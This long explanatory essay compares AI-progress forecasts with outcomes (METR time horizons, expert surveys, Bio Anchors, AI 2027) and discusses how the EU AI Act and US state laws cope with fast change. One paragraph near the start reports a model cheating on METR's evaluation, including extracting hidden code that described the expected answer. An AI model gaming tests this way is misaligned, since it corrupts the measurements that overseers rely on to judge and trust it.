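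The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's guess in March was about tasks like METR's old ones, and the tasks METR used in November were harder. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks, so it could not have used them to confirm a horizon of 27 hours or rule out one of 100.

A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks might halve a model's measured horizon. At METR's new growth rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 would have had a predecessor at about 2.7 hours in November 2025, but METR had measured Opus 4.5 at twice that at the time. The new tasks may be harder than January tasks of the same length. If they do halve measured horizons, 27 hours would correspond to about 54 on the January tasks. The January forecast would then be too low, and the March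 guess too high, each by a factor of about two.

Alternatively, Opus 4.5 may have been ahead of the trend, or growth may have slowed during 2026, since a rise from 5 hours and 20 minutes to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about five months. A researcher would need the same models' horizons on both task sets to tell these explanations apart.

Cheating by models also makes horizon estimates from 2026 harder to compare. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat, so two careful evaluators could reach quite different horizons from the same runs. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

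Even so, a hundred hours is hard to defend for public models. Adjusting the human times by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would raise 27 hours only to 62. The guess might still be right for unreleased models or for very precisely specified tasks, but the January forecast was not about either.

Cotra's case fits the pattern in Massey and Wu's experiments quite well. In January, Cotra gave too little weight to faster growth that many models had already shown. In March, Cotra revised the forecast a lot in response to one model whose horizon METR could barely measure. The January forecast was still close to the published result, but it used a wrong start date and a trend that Cotra later considered too slow, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the method. If the new tasks do understate horizons by half, the forecast matched the published result only because both were too low.

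### Whether growth will return to the slower rate

A forecast for 2027 depends on the choice of doubling time too. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 98 hours in December 2027, and a 3.6-month one gives 330.

The main reason to expect slower growth is that the break of 2024 may have had a temporary cause. Developers began to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, which had previously used little of it. Raising reinforcement learning's share of total compute from 1% to 50% multiplies the amount it uses by 50, and nobody can repeat such an increase. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. Training compute had historically grown by a factor of three or four a year, about as fast as horizons did when they doubled every seven months. If compute set that earlier pace, growth should slow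 towards it unless developers find another improvement of similar size.

People are also most likely to question the old trend when recent models look unusually good, and some of that apparent strength will be luck. A forecast should therefore usually lie between the long-run rate and a very fast recent one. The adjustment toward the long-run rate should be smaller for the acceleration since 2024, which covers many models and has a plausible cause, than for a single jump in spring 2026.

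METR's investigation of Anthropic gives some reason to expect fast growth to continue. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major limits from algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR added that its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the detailed analysis before publication. AI's growing role in research could also make up for any speed developers lose as the gains from reinforcement learning shrink.

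METR's latest doubling time shows no return to the old rate, but a long measurement window hides a recent slowdown or acceleration. METR also found no sign of levelling off in earlier data, but warns that small changes in such data can greatly shift the predicted ceiling of an S-curve.

Results from new models will show only gradually which growth rate is correct. Six months after November 2026, the two rates would give horizons of 49 and 86 hours, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in a single estimate such as the one for Opus 4.5. After a year they would give 89 and 272 hours, a threefold difference that METR could measure only if it still had long enough tasks.

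## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Cotra's forecast was one person's estimate of one number, but large groups have also been making predictions about AI since 2016, and enough of those have come due for others to score them. The groups mostly underestimated how fast test scores and revenue would rise. But they overestimated public concern about AI and progress in some other technologies, so a general tendency to underestimate change can't fully explain their errors.

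### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers until October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released. Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

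| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9% probability sometimes happen, so one such result would prove little. Four are stronger evidence, but weaker than four independent results would be, because they all resulted from better language models.

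Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

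On MATH, the superforecasters erred partly because their information was out of date. In the first round, around July 2022, they put only a 5% chance on the best 2024 score exceeding 55%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% that month. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

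Steinhardt's forecasts suggest how much a current starting point helps. Forecasters he hired in 2021 predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. In July 2022, with Minerva's score already public, Steinhardt predicted the record score a year ahead. The result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his range, close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. The earlier group's error was much larger, but two benchmarks in one year can't separate the effect of good information from skill or luck.

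### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts asked 352 researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened since. By his count, six dates were too early and six too late, and only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. He judged their overall view of progress "just right".

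AI Impacts had asked a mostly new group the same questions in summer 2022, and the results were much worse. The table shows some of the median dates from both surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
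| Answer questions with no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that had arrived later. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024. The nine early arrivals still count against the forecasts. AI had reached three of them before the survey began, yet the researchers placed them years in the future. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

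Alexander suspects that researchers choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and fifty for a hard one. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. Someone who always answers "in about six years" will be right if asked six years before a milestone, but almost six years off if asked a month before it.

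The 2016 group's record also looks worse now than it did in 2023. At that time Alexander could grade only milestones that AI had reached or that were overdue, which left out those forecast for distant dates. The researchers were about right on tasks they expected around 2020, but their forecasts for mathematics were far too late. The mathematical results of 2026 came forty years before the 2016 median for proving publishable theorems, and eleven years before the 2022 median.

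Later forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in December 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from that month. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

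Researchers' dates for human-level AI are even less stable. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them two nearly equivalent questions. The median date was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated nearly identical questions in October 2023, and the median date for the task question was 13 years earlier than in 2022.

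### Predictions for the end of 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, so some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most respondents were early in their careers or outside AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group might be expected to overestimate progress.

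Epoch AI scored the answers. Annualised revenue in the table is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column gives the share of people's 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be close to 80%.

| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
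| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

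Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the older number.

The benchmark forecasts look accurate, but the best one, for FrontierMath, was partly luck. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen o3 with forecasts from people who overreacted to it. Epoch AI's author also overreacted, writing in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

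Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They misjudged revenue and public concern, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could really help a beginner make such a weapon.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. In both cases, short-term accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust.

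### How much an outdated revenue figure explains

The revenue question allows an estimate of how much an outdated starting figure affected the forecasts. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of December, annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at OpenAI and about $0.9 billion at Anthropic, for a total of $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure that forecasters were given. The same multiple of the corrected figure, $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of about $21.8 billion, which was still $8.6 billion too low. By this estimate, the old figure accounts for 40% of the shortfall in dollars, or nearly half on a logarithmic scale.

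Epoch AI arrives at a smaller share. Many people who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only 22% of the gap.

Both calculations assume that people took the $4.7 billion for a December figure. Someone who knew it was from August had to predict sixteen months of growth instead of twelve, and going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion in sixteen months means growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. That person's error came entirely from misjudging the growth rate. The outdated baseline therefore explains between none and about half of the error.

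Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which is lower for a growing business. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two clearly used the yearly total. The rest were too vague to tell, but the confusion doesn't seem common enough to explain a twofold error.

Other surveys have also used old baselines. On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a round of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and gave 1.5 hours as the current record. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. This was already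 above the public's median, and the increase from 1.5 hours was most of what experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

An old baseline does not always make a forecast too low. Some people in the AI Digest survey used an outdated baseline of 55% on SWE-bench Verified because the organisers took several weeks to update the reference figures. The median forecast on that benchmark was still seven points too high.

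### Forecasting halfway between two trends

In October 2026 Todd compared how accurate the main groups of forecasters had been over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts had underestimated progress somewhat less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though just slightly.

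Todd's forecasts, made as a member of LEAP from August 2025, predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it on two benchmarks. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but a model reached 53% a year before that date. Todd also forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, which looked on track in October.

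Todd says the early misses happened because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how large an error this produces. Its growth rate rose from 8 to 15 points a year. A forecaster who assumed the midpoint, 11.5, would be using about three-quarters of the actual rate, and would expect thirteen months of progress to take seventeen. An error of that size could explain a forecast that is somewhat slow, but not Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, which put near-complete success more than three years too late.

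Assuming a growth rate between the old one and the newer, faster one was also sensible at the time. If growth had returned to the old rate, the same forecasts would have been too fast by about as much as they were too slow. A single wrong guess about the trend makes a whole batch of forecasts too slow, so ten such misses are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than ten independent ones.

Some forecasts failed for a reason that had little to do with trends. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public on the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to. The expert and superforecaster medians were about 20% by 2030, which was not necessarily foolish, since events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Todd, who gave 7% by the end of 2027, explains that FrontierMath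 problems have known answers, whereas an open problem seemed to need a new kind of insight. Assuming a different growth rate would not have corrected that forecast, because it rested on a judgement about what AI could do at all.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One correct public prediction among many is weak evidence of who will be right next time.

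### Reading a curve as a straight line

Todd's second explanation is that people misunderstand benchmark scores. At the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the gain from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12% will expect far too little improvement.

On the logistic curve behind Epoch's index, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so straight-line forecasts from low early scores can be too low. Suppose a model starts at 2% and each step doubles the odds. Its score rises to 4% after one step, then to 7.5%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% over the next five. A forecaster who saw only the first step and added two points for each of the next five would predict 14% instead of 57%.

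The same curve flattens near the top, where people can overestimate progress instead. The best model had already scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified when some forecasters argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Reaching the median forecast of 88% would have required nearly tripling the odds of success, but the actual rise to 80.9% multiplied them by about 1.7. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions capped the score, since only 5% to 10% of the questions seem to contain errors, and thinks the forecast could have been too high by chance.

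Small benchmarks add noise to forecast scores. In a LEAP round from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed. A comment on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving four more.

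### Whether the questions favour surprise

People who mostly score forecasts about benchmarks will conclude that forecasters underestimate AI. The best evidence for this comes from a Metaculus tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall bias in either direction.

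The forecasts balanced out overall because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish in various branches of AI. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures. Forecasts that were too high were usually much too high.

Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. Some were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers posted in six months, which depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after GPT-4's release. The tournament is better evidence that the choice of questions matters than that AI forecasts are unbiased today.

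Forecasts of benchmark scores also usually have more room to be too low than too high, because researchers tend to write new tests that current models fail. If the best score is 2% and the forecast for next year is 20%, the result can be up to 80 points above the forecast but hardly more than 18 points below it. Companies then train their models to do well on the tests that attract the most attention.

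The selection of questions cannot explain every miss. Nobody had picked revenue because it was likely to surprise, and the researchers who misjudged the milestones in 2022 were asked about a list from 2016. Todd's comparison also includes forecasts that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and these were right. The record supports the narrower claim that people have underestimated what AI can do on tasks with clear answers, and how much customers would pay for it, more consistently than they have misjudged its other effects.

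### Where the Bio Anchors forecast went wrong

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, tried to replace intuition with a calculation. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do everything people can, using the human brain as one guide. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, given that companies spend more over time, chips get cheaper, and researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The median date was 2052.

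Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, and so anticipated much of the boom in data centres. Cotra's report left out the growing length of training runs, but its main error was to assume that better algorithms would make each unit of computation 1.3 times as effective every year, when the later estimate is 3 times.

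Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. Cotra lowered the figure to 1.3, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tests than they would on general ability.

On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the source accounts for the rest. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least research.

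Over ten years, algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year compounds to a 14-fold gain, and 3 times a year to a 59,000-fold gain. Epoch AI estimates that the computation available for training grows 3.6 times a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective computation grows more than tenfold a year. With Cotra's figure of 1.3 for algorithms, it would grow 4.7 times. An increase that takes 20 years at the higher rate would take about 31 at the lower one.

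Nobody can score the forecast date yet, because no AI meets the report's definition. Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, partly because GPT models had been more impressive than expected. Others have been able to check the report's inputs, and the worst of these was a measurement of the wrong task from 2012 to 2019.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its quantitative predictions with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace,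 twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months.

The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

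The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is treated as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure from about 65% to 75% or more.

By July 2026, the AI Futures Project's preliminary estimate was about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. For the August grading, the project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so this rise is not purely a measure of AI speeding up.

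*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% does not mean that they personally expected too much. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030. Todd therefore counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although it was too fast on most measures.

The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, which participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated. The participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, three times the actual share. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to push the figure above 5%. The gap is partly due to the measure, since someone can worry a good deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the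 most important problem.

Company leaders have also predicted progress sooner than it came. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Todd calls this a small error, which is true for a product due next spring. But the upper end is three times the promised wait, and nobody knows whether that ratio holds for promises about the next decade.

In late 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini requested ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. As Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens. People who expected AI to take everyone's job and people who thought it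 useless were both overconfident.

The AI Digest ranges were much better. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of them contained the result. But giving a range was optional, and little more than a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable one. These were probably the people most used to thinking in probabilities.

### The timelines of June 2026

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's forecasts for artificial general intelligence. The institute defined it as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median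 superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they assume the event happens this century, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does turns the experts' 50% chance by 2050 into 40%, and their 75% chance by 2065 into 60%. The overall probability therefore reaches one half somewhere in the late 2050s.

These groups have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so a reader might subtract a decade or two from their forecasts. Alexander argued against such corrections in 2023 because they replace hundreds of people's estimates of their own bias with a guess. His argument is weaker now that the errors about AI's abilities have mostly gone in one direction. But those errors concern single tasks, mostly over a few years, while the institute's definition requires AI to succeed in every occupation, so the date depends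 on the slowest one. AI's earlier-than-expected success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of when it will manage the work it does worst.

Forecasters with a better recent record expect important steps much sooner, but they also revise their dates quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that would make a company's human software engineers dispensable moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, though this milestone covers only one occupation.

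A nearer-term question from the same LEAP round tests the panel's caution better. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The slow trend, a doubling every seven months, reaches eight hours in September 2027 if it starts from the old record of 1.5 hours, or in early 2027 if it starts from the Mythos figure.

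The experts' date is therefore later than the slowest established trend implies, even from the outdated starting figure, so neither an old baseline nor a compromise between two trends can explain it. The experts must have expected growth to slow sharply, or doubted that anyone could measure it. If the 80% horizon reaches the six hours that Todd predicted for the end of 2026, less than half a doubling will remain.

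## How laws and public bodies cope with fast-changing evidence

A forecaster who underestimates AI can publish a new number within weeks, as Cotra did, but a legislature that writes the same estimate into a law may need years to change it. Legal scholars call this the **pacing problem**, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Legislators write many laws as if technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt.

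Laws written around the technology of their time can become outdated as it changes. Under a 1986 US law, investigators did not need a search warrant to obtain emails that had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive at the time, so a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. Later, people kept years of email online, and investigators could obtain most of their private correspondence without a warrant. A federal appeals court required a warrant in 2010, 24 years after Congress passed the law.

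In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to greet a neighbour. The comparison leaves out that some of the slowness is deliberate, because consultations, votes and court challenges take time but also protect people from bad rules.

Even if institutions acted faster, they would still face a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that in 1908 considered dust from unsurfaced roads the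 most serious problem caused by the motor car. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they can monitor and cheaply reverse.

The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts for some 30 governments, applies the same reasoning to AI. Its January 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes. Collingridge saw knowledge as the benefit of waiting, but waiting may bring less knowledge than expected with AI, because many new studies test models that are already well behind the best ones.

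Writing on the report ended on December 5, 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, so the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about o3 before publication. In October 2025 the experts began publishing shorter updates between annual editions, saying that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. A second update followed in November and the next full edition in February 2026. The updates summarise studies sooner but don't speed up the research itself.

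### The EU AI Act and its compute threshold

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. These categories did not fit well with a model that can write poems, screen applicants and explain chemistry. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

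The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within a few months.

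Any fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above a given amount of training compute will grow at an increasing rate. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (pranmod01, 2025), a reader's notes on recent research, reports more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, with about two more added each month in 2024. It also reports that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. If it grows 4.5 times a year, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run will equal about a twentieth of the largest run's compute two years later.

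Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the rate that Bio Anchors missed. After two years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24, far below the threshold. The law would then cover some models that are no longer near the frontier and miss others as capable as those it was written for. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the weaker models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

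The Act partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Both procedures require officials to judge individual models, which is slower than counting operations but depends less on a number from 2023.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

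The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 27, six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives reasons other than AI's speed. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. This is an example of Marchant's second cause, slow institutions. The rules, which concern how people use AI, had not become obsolete.

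In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested a more flexible timetable. The rules would apply after a transition period following a decision that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than a final date. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to that decision and kept only fixed dates, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed. The rules therefore can't start early if the standards are ready sooner, but companies know exactly when they must comply.

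A fixed date in a law is credible only if the legislature is willing to keep it. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time and left the AI Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The postponement also has a large side effect, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from most of the duties until its maker significantly changes the design. Companies redesign AI products constantly, so the exemption should soon cover fewer systems, but it also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

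Other parts of the Act stayed on schedule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a general pause. General-purpose models have been subject to the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can react to new technology. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The regulation cites technological and social change since 2024 as the reason. The Commission's November proposal did not contain these bans. Legislators added them during the negotiations and still finished in under eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. A deadline probably helped, since PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that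 negotiators wanted the text adopted before August 2.

The ban can keep up with AI without being amended. A company whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such pictures must have safeguards that are adequate by the standard of the state of the art, so the requirement will rise as safeguards improve. The drawback is that a company can't look up in advance exactly what will count as adequate.

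### Review clauses in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It imposes its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe the frontier. The department cannot change them itself, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature acts.

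New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report every year. Neither state's review process has a track record yet.

Other duties in these laws apply when a specific event occurs. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Such duties keep pace with AI automatically, since a company that releases models more often must also report more often.

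Legislators could avoid the delay in updating definitions by letting a regulator change the thresholds, but some people fear giving a regulator that power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would turn much of the California and New York framework into federal law. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic who conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI but rejected it because the regulator could move the thresholds. A regulator with the power to correct an outdated threshold could also extend the law to people whom legislators meant to leave alone. In the EU, elected bodies can veto a change but don't have to draft it, which is a reasonable compromise.

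### Whether outdated data has misled policymakers

Clear cases in which newer data on AI would have changed a policy decision are hard to find. The best-documented use of old evidence is in the Omnibus. The Commission wrote no new impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. It expected the amendments to save about €297 million to €433 million. Its supporting document on their effects builds "in many cases" on the 2021 impact assessment for the original Act.

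However, the Commission also ran several consultations in 2025, one of which drew 513 responses. The delay happened mainly because standards were missing, and newer data on AI capabilities would not have produced them. Old estimates of compliance costs may have distorted the expected savings, but they probably did not determine the outcome.

Policy advice can also rely on old figures. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees called for tools to slow AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues then published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which advised the US government on how to prepare. They wrote that AI's software capabilities were doubling every seven months. That was METR's figure from March 2025, and METR had already found much faster growth among recent models. The newer figure would have strengthened their case for acting soon.

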